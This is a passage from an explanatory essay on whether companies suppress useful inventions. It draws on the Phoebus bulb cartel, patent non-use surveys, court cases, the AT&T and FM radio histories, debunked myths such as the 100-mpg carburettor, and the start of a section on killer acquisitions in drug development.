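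European bulbs were considerably more expensive, partly because of the cartel, but household electricity generally cost more there too. Few Europeans probably paid as much for a 60-watt bulb as for 15 kWh of electricity. The case for longer-lasting bulbs is stronger at the smallest sizes, because a cartel price could more easily exceed the threshold there.

Bright reached a similar conclusion without this calculation. For many American users, the cheapest bulb life would have been much shorter than 1,000 hours, both in 1912 and in the 1940s. Manufacturers chose a somewhat longer life than they had calculated to be best, to spare customers frequent bulb changes.

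However, a cost comparison leaves out some users. A bulb in a high ceiling may be expensive to replace even if the bulb itself is cheap. Some customers had very cheap electricity, and others might have accepted a slightly dimmer room to change bulbs less often. Bright also points out that lampshades often wasted a quarter of the light, so a 1% or 2% gain in efficiency could matter less to a household than a longer-lasting bulb.

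### What is proved and what is disputed

The correspondence proves that the members agreed on limits, tested one another's bulbs and imposed fines. It also shows that leading members wanted bulbs to burn out sooner so that they could sell more. The evidence of motive against Phoebus is much stronger than in most accusations of suppression, which depend on a disappointed inventor's account.

Krajewski goes further and concludes that the cartel undoubtedly hurt consumers, chiefly through the 1,000-hour limit. The electricity calculation makes that doubtful. If the fall from 1,800 to 1,205 hours followed the usual trade-off between bulb life and efficiency, users got about 6% more light for their electricity. For a 60-watt bulb, the extra light was worth more than the lost hours unless the bulb cost more than about 16 kWh of electricity.

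This defence depends on the makers having turned the shorter life into extra light. If they shortened it by using a worse filament instead, users lost hours and gained nothing. Measurements of light per watt from the same factories over the same years would largely settle which they did. Krajewski describes experiments on the composition and shape of the tungsten wire, which could have served either purpose. In his IEEE Spectrum article, he objects that the members never tried to develop a bulb that was both brighter and longer-lived.

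Such improvements were possible. Irving Langmuir, a GE scientist, found that filling a bulb with gas slowed the evaporation of the filament. When GE applied this to its 100-watt bulb in 1917, efficiency rose by about a quarter without shortening the bulb's life. Later refinements raised efficiency to 16.2 lumens per watt by 1938. GE could have used some of these gains to make bulbs last longer, but it almost always chose efficiency instead. That was probably right for most users, but they had little opportunity to choose.

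Bright's main complaint is this lack of choice. GE would not add a long-life bulb to its standard range, although it made them to order for some large buyers such as railways. The cartel's limit had a similar effect in Europe. The cartel fined members whose bulbs lasted longer than 1,000 hours, which would have been unnecessary if customers really wanted 1,000-hour bulbs.

During the war, German bulb makers raised the standard life to 1,500 hours, while insisting that it return to 1,000 as soon as peace came. They could clearly have made longer-lasting bulbs at any time, though a country at war may also have valued materials and labour more than efficient lighting.

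The harm from high prices is clearer. Krajewski cites the historian Günther Luxbacher's estimate that bulb prices fell by almost half in the 1920s while productivity more than quadrupled. Bright found that prices were highest where the cartel had the most control, as in the Netherlands and Germany. High prices also made it more expensive for users to replace bulbs that burned out early.

### Competitors, patents and the war

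The cartel began to weaken after about six years. Its sales fell by more than 20% between 1930 and 1933, although the lighting market as a whole was growing. The cartel had used patent licences to control who could make bulbs and where they could sell them, but GE's basic patents expired in 1929, 1930 and 1933. Members also quarrelled.

Outsiders took advantage of the high prices. In 1931 consumer cooperatives in Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland set up their own manufacturer, Luma. Phoebus closely watched the Swedish cooperative movement, and Krajewski reports that the cartel's countermeasures included restricting wire supplies and fighting over patents. Luma survived, came to account for about 30% of Swedish production and forced the cartel to cut its prices there. Japan had hundreds of small factories outside the cartel and exported most of its bulbs, though many were miniature.

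The cartel survived all of this. Members still made most of Europe's bulbs in 1939, and average bulb life kept falling in years when sales also fell. They had extended their agreement to 1955, but the war made coordination impossible, and the agreement became void in 1940.

GE's arrangements lasted longer before American courts dealt with them. GE's 1911 court settlement changed little, and in 1926 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a second suit. The government tried again in 1941. *United States v. General Electric Co* (Forman, 1949) summarises the complaint, which alleged that GE used patent licences to run a system much like the cartel's. Westinghouse, its largest licensee, could make only 22.4% of the two companies' combined domestic sales in 1927, a limit that rose to 25.4% by 1930. It paid GE a royalty of 1% on sales within its quota and 30% on anything above it. Smaller licensees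 had to let GE inspect their books and factories.

The government also accused GE of shortening the life of torch bulbs. According to Bright, GE wanted to replace bulbs that outlasted three batteries with bulbs that lasted about as long as one. Battery makers accepted a two-battery bulb in 1925, and nobody publicised the change. In 1933 GE added a one-battery bulb for 7 cents, 2 cents less than the longer-lived type. Users got a somewhat stronger beam, but Bright thought the main purpose was to sell more bulbs. He found the benefit of a shorter life to users much less clear than for household bulbs.

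In 1949, Judge Phillip Forman ruled that GE and several other companies had broken antitrust law. The role of profit in setting bulb life was one factor in his decision, according to Wikipedia, but the case was mainly about monopoly. Time's *Government Lights Out* reported that Forman found the companies had monopolised bulb manufacturing through their control of patents. He ordered GE to open its existing bulb patents to the public, and ordered the defendants to share future patents with the rest of the industry and end all their bulb agreements with one another.

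## Unused patents: surveys, court cases and company histories

Few firms that shelve an invention leave letters as frank as the lamp makers', but many leave a patent. Since the early 2000s, economists have asked thousands of inventors what became of their patents. Between a third and a half were unused, meaning the owner neither used the invention nor licensed it. An unused patent is called "blocking" if the owner holds it to stop rivals and "sleeping" if it serves no active purpose.

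### What inventors report

Giuri, Mariani and colleagues (*Inventors and invention processes in Europe*, 2007) contacted the inventors of 27,531 European patents from 1993 to 1997 in six countries and got answers about 9,017 of them. They asked whether the owner had used or licensed the invention, and how important blocking competitors and other motives had been in the decision to patent. About 36% of the patents were unused, split almost evenly between those meant to block competitors and "sleeping" patents, which were unused for other reasons.

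Large companies left about 40% of their patents unused, compared with 18% for small ones. Giuri and colleagues give two possible reasons. Patenting costs a large company relatively little, so it probably patents minor inventions that it is less likely to need. A large company may also gain more than a small one from keeping newcomers out. Only the second reason involves suppression, and the survey could not separate the two.

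*Used, blocking and sleeping patents* (Torrisi, Gambardella and colleagues, 2016) analysed a larger survey, which covered patent applications from 2003 to 2005 and added the United States, Japan, Israel and more of Europe. Of the business patents in the study, 60.6% were in use, 13.1% were sleeping and 26.3% fell under "strategic non-use".

That last label means only that the patent was unused and that the inventor remembered blocking competitors as an important reason for filing it. Nobody asked why it had gone unused. Blocking was an important motive for 67% of all the patents and also for 67% of the unused ones. On these figures, a patent filed to block rivals was no more likely to go unused than any other.

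In *Win, lose or draw?*, Walsh, Lee and Jung (2016) asked inventors why their patents went unused. They sampled inventions from 2000 to 2003 that had at least one US inventor and for which the owner had sought patents in the United States, Europe and Japan. Of the 1,618 patents that could be classified as used or unused, 45% were unused. Inventors could give several reasons. The most common was that the firm was still exploring the commercial possibilities (48% of unused patents), followed by blocking other firms (35%) and a change in the technology or market that had made the invention less valuable (30%).

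| Survey | Unused, share of all patents | Unused and linked to blocking, share of all patents |
|---|---|---|
| Giuri and colleagues | 36% | 18.7% (motive at filing) |
| Torrisi and colleagues | 39% | 26.3% (motive at filing) |
| Walsh and colleagues | 45% | 17% (one reason for non-use), 3% (the only kind of reason) |

The 3% and the 17% are the most useful figures here because they come from a question about non-use itself, but they are not estimates of suppression. Inventors may not know why their employers dropped an invention. The sample also leaves out patents that owners thought too minor to file in three places, and Walsh and colleagues say this may lower the share of patents held to keep rivals out.

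Walsh and colleagues also found that such patents were more common, relative to patents in commercial use, where firms faced more competitors. Torrisi and colleagues found more strategic non-use where several parties had competed for the same patent. This pattern fits the explanation that firms in crowded fields collect patents to protect products they already sell, or to use in bargaining if a rival sues. If firms were mainly shelving good products to protect a monopoly, one would expect the opposite pattern, since a firm with many competitors has less profit to protect.

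Estimates of non-use also depend heavily on how researchers look for use. *Patent Nonuse and the Role of Public Interest as a Deterrent* (Saunders, 2002) cites older estimates of non-use ranging from 40% to 90%. Bottai, De Rassenfosse and Raiteri (2025) searched the web for signs that anyone had commercialised 3,070 patents from a US defence research programme for small businesses, and found such signs for only 21.5%. Small companies in the survey by Giuri and colleagues had used or licensed about 82% of their patents. Defence research may be further from the market, but the web search probably also missed some products that leave no trace online.

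### Why an unused patent is not yet a suppressed technology

A patent office does not check whether an invention would sell or whether it is better than what people already use. An unused patent is therefore not enough to settle most of the five tests for suppression: whether the technology worked well enough, whether users would have been better off at its full cost, and why the owner did nothing with it.

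A patent that a firm holds purely to block rivals also doesn't have to cover a better product. Walsh and colleagues mention that du Pont patented more than 200 substitutes for nylon in the 1940s to protect nylon itself. Buyers could still get nylon, but they may have lost a cheaper alternative.

A patent also publishes the invention and eventually expires, after which anyone may use it.

### Matching patents to products

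To avoid the limits of surveys, researchers have recently compared the text of patents with descriptions of products. In *Patents to Products*, Argente, Baslandze and colleagues (2023) used shop-scanner records of consumer goods sold between 2006 and 2015, from yogurt to lamps, covering about 35,000 firms. They sorted the products into categories and assigned each of the firms' patents to the category whose text it most resembled.

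A 10% rise in a firm's patent filings was associated with a 0.4% rise in new products the following year, though the link was much weaker for large firms. Market leaders' patents were also associated with extra revenue that did not come from their new products, and after leaders filed more patents, competitors introduced fewer products in the same category. Neither was true of smaller firms' patents.

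In Kellogg Insight's *How Big Companies Use Patents to Play Defense* (2026), Sara Moreira, one of the researchers, attributes the pattern to cannibalisation (another name for the replacement effect) and to how little one more patent costs a large company.

This is better evidence that patents protect incumbents than the surveys are, because it does not rely on people's memories of motives. It is weaker evidence that leaders are withholding better products. Leaders' patents received fewer citations from later patents and were worded more like earlier ones, which suggests that many of the unused ideas were minor. If shoppers missed out on valuable products, these were more likely ones that competitors never launched.

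The 2023 draft also estimated that 61.6% of an average firm's filings, and 83.5% of those of the largest firms, were strategic, meaning they deterred rivals without leading to a product. These figures come from a model, not a count of patents. In the model, a firm decides once whether to patent an idea and whether to sell it, so the model hardly allows for inventions that firms try to develop and then abandon. Walsh and colleagues found that such failures contributed to 55% of non-use. The abstract of the 2025 version by Argente and colleagues omits the estimate.

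Harford, He and Qiu (2026), in *The Value of Corporate Patent Utilization*, applied a similar method to product launches by US companies from 2002 to 2022. They count a patent as used if the similarity between its text and the description of one of the same firm's new products ranks in the top fifth of all the pairs they compared. Because this cutoff is relative, the measure can show which firms use more of their patents but not how many they use. Firms that used more of their patents later launched more products and gained market share, especially in competitive markets.

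For most companies, leaving patents unused looks more like a weakness than a clever strategy. Harford and colleagues give the example of Kodak, whose engineers applied for a patent on a digital camera in 1977. Managers kept the camera out of the product line because they feared it would reduce film sales. Other companies sold digital cameras, and Kodak filed for bankruptcy in 2012.

### The right not to use a patent

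American courts have mostly allowed patent owners to leave their inventions unused. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Continental Paper Bag Co. v. Eastern Paper Bag Co.* (1908). Eastern owned a patent on a machine for making paper bags but had never put it to use. It sued Continental for infringement, and Continental argued that a court should not help an owner keep an invention idle.

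The Court ruled for Eastern by eight votes to one, holding that a patent owner, like any owner of property, is free "to use or not use it, without question of motive". According to the record, Eastern wanted to avoid the expense of replacing its existing machines. The Court did not consider this unreasonable, and noted that nobody had shown that the supply of bags had fallen or that prices had risen. It left open whether a court might refuse an injunction in another case because of the public interest.

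Eastern came closer to suppression than most holders of unused patents in the surveys. It kept a competitor from using a machine it did not intend to use itself, for a reason that follows from the replacement effect. The case falls short on the test of benefit to users, because the new machine may not have made bags better or, after counting the cost of the machine, cheaper.

The Court was stricter when companies combined their patents. In *Hartford-Empire Co. v. United States* (1945), the leading makers of glass containers and glass-making machinery had pooled their patents and used the licences to decide who could make what. By 1938, machines licensed under the pool produced about 94% of the country's machine-made glass containers. In unusually direct evidence of motive, an internal Hartford-Empire memo said one purpose of its patents was to "fence in" competing machines and keep them from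 reaching an improved stage.

The Court agreed that the companies had broken antitrust law, but it overturned an order that they license their patents for free and allowed them to charge reasonable royalties. It also repeated that a patent owner has no duty to use an invention or let others use it. The companies' offence was agreeing with one another, so Hartford-Empire would have been much harder to punish if it had written the same memo and acted on it alone.

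In *Special Equipment Co. v. Coe* (1945), a company that had already applied for a patent on a machine sought another on part of it. The lower court refused the second patent because it thought the company meant to leave the invention unused and hold the patent only to protect the full machine. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four because the record did not establish any such intention.

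Justice William Douglas, dissenting in *Special Equipment Co. v. Coe*, wanted to abolish the right to suppress an invention. He pointed out that this right had entered the law more than a century after the first patent act, and he thought it inconsistent with the constitutional purpose of patents, which is to promote progress. Some older authority supported him. Saunders and Levine quote a judge who held in 1886 that a patent owner must either use the patent or let others use it on reasonable terms. Justice Rutledge, who also dissented, declined to join Douglas's argument because the trial court had heard no evidence about intent to suppress.

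Douglas lost, and under current US patent law, refusing to use or license a patent is not misuse. Owners can still collect damages for infringement of patents they do not use. Saunders notes that Minolta was ordered to pay Honeywell $127.5 million in 1991 for infringing an autofocus patent that Honeywell was not using.

If motive is legally irrelevant, as these rulings imply, neither side in a lawsuit has much reason to search company files for it. The small number of proven cases of suppression by a single firm is therefore weak evidence that such suppression is rare. Antitrust suits over agreements between firms are a much better source of internal memos, so the court record probably overstates the share of suppression that firms carry out together.

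### The answering machine at Bell Laboratories

The strongest evidence that a single firm shelved a technology comes from the records of AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system. The historian Mark Clark used them in *Suppressing Innovation* (1993) to trace the company's work on magnetic recording. By 1934 Clarence Hickman, an engineer at AT&T's research arm, Bell Laboratories, had built an answering machine that recorded callers' messages on magnetised steel tape, but AT&T did not offer it to the public.

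AT&T's managers feared that people would use the telephone less if they knew that someone could record a call. Business customers might stop negotiating by phone if someone could later use a recording to dispute a written contract, and others might avoid saying anything embarrassing. This motive differs slightly from the replacement effect because AT&T was protecting its main service, not an older recorder. But the reasoning is the same, since the new product might lose the company more revenue from calls than it earned.

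The case is strong on most of the tests. The machine worked, and AT&T controlled it. AT&T also barred customers from connecting other companies' equipment to its lines, so a competitor could not easily have supplied one. The evidence of motive comes from inside the company. Ordinary commercial failure does not explain the outcome, because AT&T never tried to sell the machine.

The benefit to users is less certain. Hickman's prototype was about six feet tall, and few households could have afforded anything like it during the Depression, though businesses and doctors might have. The worry about privacy was also reasonable. When federal regulators approved the recording of telephone calls in 1947, they required a warning beep.

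AT&T could delay magnetic recording only in the United States. German companies developed better recorders that used coated tape, and these spread to the United States after the Second World War. AT&T's ban on connecting outside equipment lasted until regulators opened the network in the *Carterfone* decision of 1968. American users waited about fifteen years for good tape recorders, but AT&T was responsible for only part of that delay, since practical machines also needed cheaper tape and electronics. They waited more than thirty years for the general right to plug in an answering machine of their choice, and AT&T was responsible for most of that delay.

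Walsh and colleagues describe a 1930s internal audit of more than 9,000 AT&T patents, which found that almost half had been commercialised. About 70% of the rest had failed, and the company still had hopes for the other 30%. AT&T's own figures therefore suggested that it suppressed nothing, even though it held back the answering machine in the same decade. A survey can show that suppression is uncommon, but it can easily miss an important case.

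### FM radio

In the story of FM radio, a large company is again blamed for protecting its older business, but the evidence is more mixed. Edwin Armstrong received his main FM patents in 1933. FM greatly reduced static, and Armstrong showed that it worked in tests from the Empire State Building, which he ran with help from the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). In 1935 RCA asked him to remove the equipment to make room for its television experiments.

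RCA had good reasons to oppose FM, because it earned money from AM stations, receivers and patents and was counting on television for growth. But it did not own Armstrong's invention, so it could not shelve it. Armstrong licensed other manufacturers, including General Electric, and commercial FM broadcasting began in 1941. RCA offered a flat payment of $1 million for a licence, which Armstrong refused because other companies were paying royalties. The size of the offer suggests that RCA was not simply trying to keep FM off the market.

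The worst setback came in 1945, when the Federal Communications Commission moved FM to a higher frequency band and gave part of the old band to television. The change made several hundred thousand receivers obsolete. The commission said it would avoid interference caused by the upper atmosphere. Armstrong disputed this, and his supporters suspected that RCA had influenced the decision. RCA plainly stood to gain, but that does not prove it influenced the commission.

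FM did not overtake AM in American listening until the late 1970s, more than forty years after Armstrong's patents. Much of that delay has other explanations. Radio production halted during the war, soon after the first commercial FM stations opened, and listeners had to buy a new set to hear programmes that were often the same as those on AM. Armstrong sued RCA in 1948 for using FM without paying, and RCA settled for about $1 million in 1954, after his death.

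FM radio clearly worked and probably benefited users, but it is at best a partial example of a company withholding a technology. RCA stalled and fought over royalties, but it could not keep FM off the air, and several companies sold it within a few years.

### The dispute over the historical cases

Saunders and Levine treat suppression as a real and continuing practice. Howells (2005) concludes that most claims of deliberate suppression rest on a misreading of the evidence. His Aarhus School of Business working paper, *Are Patents used to Suppress Useful Technology?*, re-examines the cases in two influential articles, by Richard Dunford (1987) and by Robert Merges and Richard Nelson (1990). Howells regards a patent as a "development prospect", something like a mining claim, which gives its owner a reason to invest in exploring an idea. On this view, the famous patent fights are examples of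 courts and patent offices handling unusual cases badly rather than of companies suppressing inventions.

Merges and Nelson's main complaint was that patents are often too broad, which is a different claim from suppression. Four of the cases that Howells disputes are well enough known to judge separately:

| Case | What happened | Was it suppression? |
|---|---|---|
| Edison's carbon filament | Edison's company sold the lamp itself, and used the courts in the early 1890s to stop rivals making similar ones. | Probably not. Users could buy the invention, though from fewer sellers. |
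| The Selden car patent | George Selden claimed the petrol car and collected royalties from manufacturers. Henry Ford refused to pay and won on appeal in 1911. | No. The patent made cars dearer but kept no better car off the market for long. |
| Early radio valves | Different companies held patents on parts of the same valve, so none could lawfully make it alone. Wartime orders and later cross-licensing ended the deadlock. | No. The delay was real, but no single owner chose it. |
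| The Wright brothers' wing patent | The Wrights sued makers whose aircraft used a different and arguably better method of control. A patent pool ended the dispute in 1917. | Possibly. They tried to block a rival's design to protect their own income. |

Howells is right about most of these. In the first three cases, it is hard to find anyone who withheld a better product from the public. The Wrights are harder to excuse, because they tried to block a design that may have been better than their own. But competitors kept building aircraft during the lawsuit, so the loss to users is uncertain.

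The criticism does not apply to every case in Saunders and Levine's catalogue. A theory about the proper scope of patents does not explain why AT&T kept Bell's magnetic recorder from customers, or the case of Liggett's safer cigarette. Saunders adds that after 1975 lawyers attended every meeting about the cigarette project and collected the notes afterwards. Companies do not usually take such precautions with a product that has merely failed.

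Other entries are weaker evidence of shelving than they look. Saunders says that Xerox allegedly built a thicket of unused patents around its plain-paper copier, but this complaint was more about monopoly than about a missing product. Xerox sold the copier, so customers had the technology, and a court found that the company had not broken antitrust law.

The case of the anaemia drug EPO shows that the catalogue can establish little about benefits. In 2002 Saunders wrote that a new protein increased the body's uptake of EPO ten- to fifty-fold. Two years later, Saunders and Levine put the increase at 10% to 50%, which might not have justified the cost of developing another drug, although the earlier figure would have transformed the treatment. Saunders also quotes the laboratory's licensing officer as saying that other companies turned the protein down because Amgen held all the rights to EPO.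 If so, Amgen's patents mattered more than its refusal, because without them a competitor could have tested the idea.

Saunders and Levine hoped to predict which inventions firms would suppress. They expected radical inventions to be at greater risk, but found every type among their twenty cases and eventually gave up on a predictive model. They also hypothesized that suppression is more likely in markets with few competitors. The cases seemed to support this, but Saunders and Levine lacked the market data to be sure. AT&T's answering machine fits the hypothesis well. The company could keep it in the laboratory without losing customers, because they had no other telephone network to join.

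## Popular stories of suppressed inventions, checked

AT&T could hold back the answering machine because it let nobody connect one to its telephone lines. In most popular stories of suppression, no company had that kind of control. Of the five stories below, only the miracle carburettor has almost no factual basis. Each of the other four starts from a real object or event: a light bulb that still burns, an antitrust conviction, a fleet of crushed cars and a camera that worked.

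### Did anyone build it once the patent expired?

To get a patent, an inventor has to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it, and the patent office publishes the description. American patents used to last 17 years from the date of grant, and since 1995 new ones have normally lasted 20 years from the date of application. A company may buy a patent and leave it unused, but doing so does not extend the patent's term. Once the patent expires, anyone may build the invention, including firms with no older product to protect.

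Patent expiry provides a strong check on stories that a company bought a superior invention and buried it. If nobody built the invention in the decades after its patent ran out, it was probably not much good. The check can't rule out a delay during the patent's 17-year term. It is also weaker when the invention depends on something outside the patent, such as access to a telephone network.

### The 100-mile-per-gallon carburettor

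A carburettor is the part of an older petrol engine that mixes fuel with air. In the usual story, someone invented one that let an ordinary car travel 100 or 200 miles on a gallon, and an oil or car company bought the rights and hid it.

The fact-checking site Snopes traces the legend to Charles Nelson Pogue, a Canadian inventor. In 1936 a trade magazine reported that a car with his carburettor had gone 1,879 miles on 14.5 gallons, or about 130 miles per gallon, and a Winnipeg car dealer claimed 217. That November a newspaper ran a headline promising 400, according to Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *What happened to carburetor that got 400 mpg?* No reputable outsider got to measure the results. P. M. Heldt, the engineering editor of Automotive Industries magazine, looked at a sketch of the device and found nothing new in it.

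Pogue's patents are more modest. He thought ordinary carburettors wasted fuel by letting droplets into the engine, so he used heat from the exhaust to vaporise all the petrol first. In *Carburetor* (1935), he wrote that an earlier version had run with "far less consumption of fuel", but he gave no mileage.

The energy in petrol limits the mileage any carburettor can achieve. *100 mpg on gasoline* (2011), a post on the physics blog Do the Math, puts that energy at 132 megajoules per US gallon. At 67 miles per hour, a typical saloon has to overcome about 527 newtons of air resistance and about 100 newtons of resistance from the tyres. A gallon would therefore take it about 131 miles if the engine turned all of the energy into motion. At a more realistic efficiency of 20%, a gallon takes it 26 miles.

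Drivers in 1936 usually went more slowly, which greatly reduces fuel use. But even at a steady 30 miles per hour, a boxy car of the same size and weight (with a drag coefficient of 0.6) would need an engine about 76% efficient to travel 200 miles on a US gallon. If the claims referred to the larger gallon used in Canada, the engine would need to be 63% efficient. The best diesel engines in ships and locomotives reach about 50%. A light, streamlined car driven slowly can do 100 miles per gallon, but a new carburettor doesn't change a car's weight or shape.

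Better vaporising could not save much fuel either. In a modern car, incomplete combustion wastes only about 3% of the fuel's energy, while around 60% is lost as heat, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Conventional Vehicle Energy Use* (2015). Engines in the 1930s burned fuel less completely, but better burning alone could have raised mileage tenfold only if nine-tenths of the petrol had been leaving the engine unburned.

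Pogue's carburettor patents, from the first, *Carburetor* (Pogue 1930), to the last, *Carburetor* (Pogue 1936), had all expired by January 1953, so any manufacturer could use his designs. When oil prices quadrupled in 1973–74, nearly every petrol car still had a carburettor, and Japanese and European makers were competing to sell Americans economical cars. None of them adopted Pogue's design.

In the 1970s Tom Ogle of El Paso claimed 100 miles per gallon with a similar device that ran a car on petrol fumes. Farm Show's *100 Mpg Carburetors* reports that a Seattle firm, Advanced Fuel Systems, bought the manufacturing rights and tried to sell the device, but gave up. It burned the lighter parts of the petrol and left a thick black oil behind, so it could do well on a short test but not in daily use. That might explain some sincere testimonials for other vapour carburettors. The US Environmental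 Protection Agency evaluated more than ninety devices claimed to save fuel, and according to *The Evaluation of Retrofit Devices for the Improvement of Fuel Economy*, only five did so without increasing emissions.

Pogue told a reporter in 1953 that he had never claimed 200 miles per gallon, or even half that. He said that politicians and oil company representatives had pressured him, but also that he and a partner had spent $200,000 trying to manufacture the carburettor and found it too expensive to make. According to Farm Show, he later admitted that the carburettor didn't work and blamed changes in how refineries made petrol. Neither explanation involves a company buying the invention to suppress it.

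### The bulb in Livermore

A light bulb in a fire station in Livermore, California, has burned since 1901 with a few interruptions. Hundreds of people came to its birthday party in June 2026, according to the City of Livermore's *Centennial Bulb 125th Birthday Celebration* (2026). Many people take the bulb as proof that manufacturers once made bulbs to last and then stopped.

Popular Science's *The world's oldest lightbulb has been shining for 125 years* points out that the bulb draws only 4 watts and is dimmer than an ordinary 4-watt bulb. Accounts of its original power range from 30 to 60 watts. Its filament runs cool, which makes any filament last longer but give off less light. The firefighters also almost never switch the bulb off, which spares the filament most of the strain of heating up and cooling down.

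Debora Katz, a physicist at the US Naval Academy, tested bulbs of the same make with her students. Centennial Bulb's *Annapolis Tests* reports that the filament is about eight times as thick as the wire in a modern bulb and behaves like carbon, not tungsten. Katz wasn't sure that these differences explain the long life, and thought this particular bulb might be a fluke. A single surviving bulb is also poor evidence about the average bulb its maker sold.

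The expired patent is less helpful here, because Katz's students found that it described the shape of the filament and the glass, but not what the filament was made of or which gas surrounded it. People still own bulbs of the same make, though, and can take them apart. In Centennial Bulb's *A Shelby Bulbs*, Bernice Mills used X-rays and a surface analysis to confirm that a filament was carbon throughout and about 0.08 millimetres thick. A manufacturer could copy that today, but few customers would want the bulb. Bulb makers gave up carbon because tungsten produces far more light from the same electricity.

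The Phoebus cartel did shorten the life of light bulbs, but it started more than two decades after the Livermore bulb was lit, and it limited a brighter, more efficient kind of bulb.

### General Motors and the streetcars

Many Americans have heard that General Motors (GM) bought up the country's streetcar lines and tore them out to sell buses and cars. Bradford Snell, a staff lawyer for a Senate subcommittee, made the best-known accusation in 1974, and the 1988 film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit* popularised a similar fictional plot.

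GM did break the law. GM, Firestone, Standard Oil of California, Phillips Petroleum and Mack Trucks invested in National City Lines, a company that was buying local transit systems. In return, National City Lines agreed to buy its buses, tyres and fuel from the investors. In 1949 a federal jury in Chicago convicted the companies of conspiring to monopolise the sale of buses and supplies to these transit systems, but acquitted them of conspiring to monopolise the transit business itself. The court fined GM $5,000.

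Streetcars were in trouble well before National City Lines got involved. City contracts often held fares at five cents while wages and prices rose, and many companies also had to pave the street around their tracks. Cars drew away passengers and blocked the tracks. Buses needed no rails or overhead wires and could easily change routes. Cities where National City Lines never operated also switched to buses. Paris gave up its trams in the late 1930s and London in 1952.

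Still, ownership probably mattered in some places. An affiliate of National City Lines took over Sacramento's streetcars in 1943–44 and closed them within three years. A transit company financed by makers of buses and tyres had an extra reason to prefer buses, even where streetcars might have lasted another decade.

Nobody hid the faster, quieter streetcar that a group of streetcar operators developed in the 1930s, and any transit company could order it. Thousands went into service, but most cities that bought them eventually switched to buses. The conspiracy over supplies was real, but it does not explain why streetcars disappeared from most cities.

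### GM's electric car

The EV1 is a stronger case against the same company. GM began leasing this two-seat electric car in 1996 and built about 1,100. It ended the programme in 2003, took the cars back and crushed most of them. Some drivers had begged to keep theirs, and in 2005 supporters offered $1.9 million for the last 78, but GM refused. The 2006 documentary *Who Killed the Electric Car?* blamed carmakers, oil companies, regulators and others.

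GM's EV1 electric car worked and many of its drivers loved it, but GM chose to withdraw it, for reasons that are disputed. GM said it had spent about $1 billion, had leased only about 800 cars in four years and could no longer get spare parts. Critics replied that GM had barely advertised the car and had made it hard to lease. Early versions went well under 100 miles on a charge in ordinary use, and later ones with better batteries went somewhat further. The market for a two-seater with that range and cost was probably small.

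Regulation gave GM another motive to withdraw the EV1. In 1990 California required that 2% of the cars the largest carmakers sold there in 1998 produce no emissions, rising to 10% in 2003. The industry fought the rule, and the state weakened it several times, including in 2003. A popular EV1 would have made it harder for GM to argue that the rule was unworkable. This motive is plausible, but critics have no evidence for it as clear as Anton Philips's letter about long-life bulbs. Rick Wagoner, GM's chief executive, said in 2006 that ending the programme was his worst decision, though he thought it had hurt the company's image rather than its profits.

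Other companies could build electric cars, and Tesla began delivering one in 2008. It cost around $100,000, which suggests that batteries were still a serious obstacle. Patents may also have delayed cheaper electric cars by a few years. The later EV1s used nickel-metal hydride batteries, and in 2001 the oil company Texaco bought GM's share of the venture that made them. A 2004 patent settlement then restricted a Toyota-linked battery maker's North American sales of large nickel-metal hydride batteries for some vehicles until 2010. Carmakers got around this by using lithium-ion batteries.

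### Kodak's digital camera

The first digital camera was poor, a fact missing from the usual story that Kodak buried it to protect its film sales. Steven Sasson, a young Kodak engineer, built the prototype in 1975. It weighed nearly 4 kilograms, took black-and-white pictures of 0.01 megapixels, and needed 23 seconds to record each one on a cassette tape. Sasson guessed that digital cameras would need 15 to 20 years to compete with film, which turned out to be about right.

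Kodak published the design in a patent that was granted in 1978 and had expired by 1997. Before it expired, competitors could license the patent or use different designs. Fuji showed a digital camera with a memory card in 1988. Digital cameras did not reach a mass market until the late 1990s, once sensors, memory and home computers had become cheap enough, so Kodak could not have given the public a good one in 1975.

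A better example of shelving came in 1989, when Sasson and a colleague, Robert Hills, built a much more practical camera that managers declined to sell. But Kodak began selling digital cameras to professionals in 1991, and by the mid-2000s it was one of the leading sellers to American consumers. It also earned more than $3 billion from licensing its digital imaging patents after 2001, mostly from inventions made after Sasson's first camera. Because Kodak collected money when its rivals sold digital cameras, it had little reason to keep the cameras off the market. Its slowness hurt its shareholders far more than it hurt photographers.

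### How the stories outlive the evidence

The carburettor legend includes a reason why there is no evidence for it. In versions that Snopes collected, a couple buys a new car and finds that it uses hardly any petrol. Then strangers tinker with the engine, or the factory takes the car back, so no working example is left to test. People were telling this story in Philadelphia by 1948. In a British variant, an old man writes to a manufacturer about a kitchen bulb that has burned for sixty years, and the company offers him £1,000 for it because it had bought the patent for an everlasting bulb in the 1920s and suppressed it. But that patent would have expired long before he wrote.

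People who believe these stories also tend to overlook an invention's drawbacks, such as the Livermore bulb's dim light, and the competition between firms. An oil company that wanted to suppress a 200-mile-per-gallon carburettor would have had to pay off every carmaker in the world, since any of them could have used it to win customers.

The partly true stories are harder to dismiss because anyone who looks them up will find a real conviction or a real crushed car. People usually add a larger plan to these facts. They turn a scheme to sell tyres and buses into a plot to destroy public transport, and a car that GM withdrew into one that millions of people were ready to buy. It helps to check exactly what the court decided or what the product could do at the time.

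### What expired patents cannot reveal

A company can avoid publishing an invention by keeping it as a trade secret, which has no expiry date. If the company then abandons the invention, no one can look it up twenty years later to see whether it would have worked.

Most AI methods are of this kind. Frontier developers publish some research and hold some patents, but they keep secret much of their training data, code and know-how, and the trained parameters of most of their best models. Mills could take apart an old bulb to learn what the patent had left out, but a customer who pays for access to an AI model receives only its output. If the company never releases a model, customers don't receive its output either.

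Outsiders cannot confirm or refute a rumour that an AI company is withholding a breakthrough unless they have the company's internal records or an evaluator with access to them. If a rival later found the same method, that would show that the method works, but not that the company had found it earlier and held it back.

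## Buying a rival's project to end it: the evidence on killer acquisitions

Drug development is harder to keep secret than AI development. A drug company has to file patents early, run clinical trials in set phases and seek regulatory approval, and most of these steps leave a record. Researchers can therefore follow a project between owners and see whether work stopped after a competitor bought it. Cunningham and colleagues, whose model of killer acquisitions builds on the replacement effect, used such records to estimate how often companies buy a project to end it.

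### Following 16,015 drug projects

The projects, started by 4,637 companies between 1989 and 2010, came from Pharmaprojects, a commercial database. It lists events for each project, such as a new patent application or the registration of a clinical trial. Cunningham and colleagues matched the projects to records of takeovers and found that 22% had changed hands when another company bought the firm that started them.

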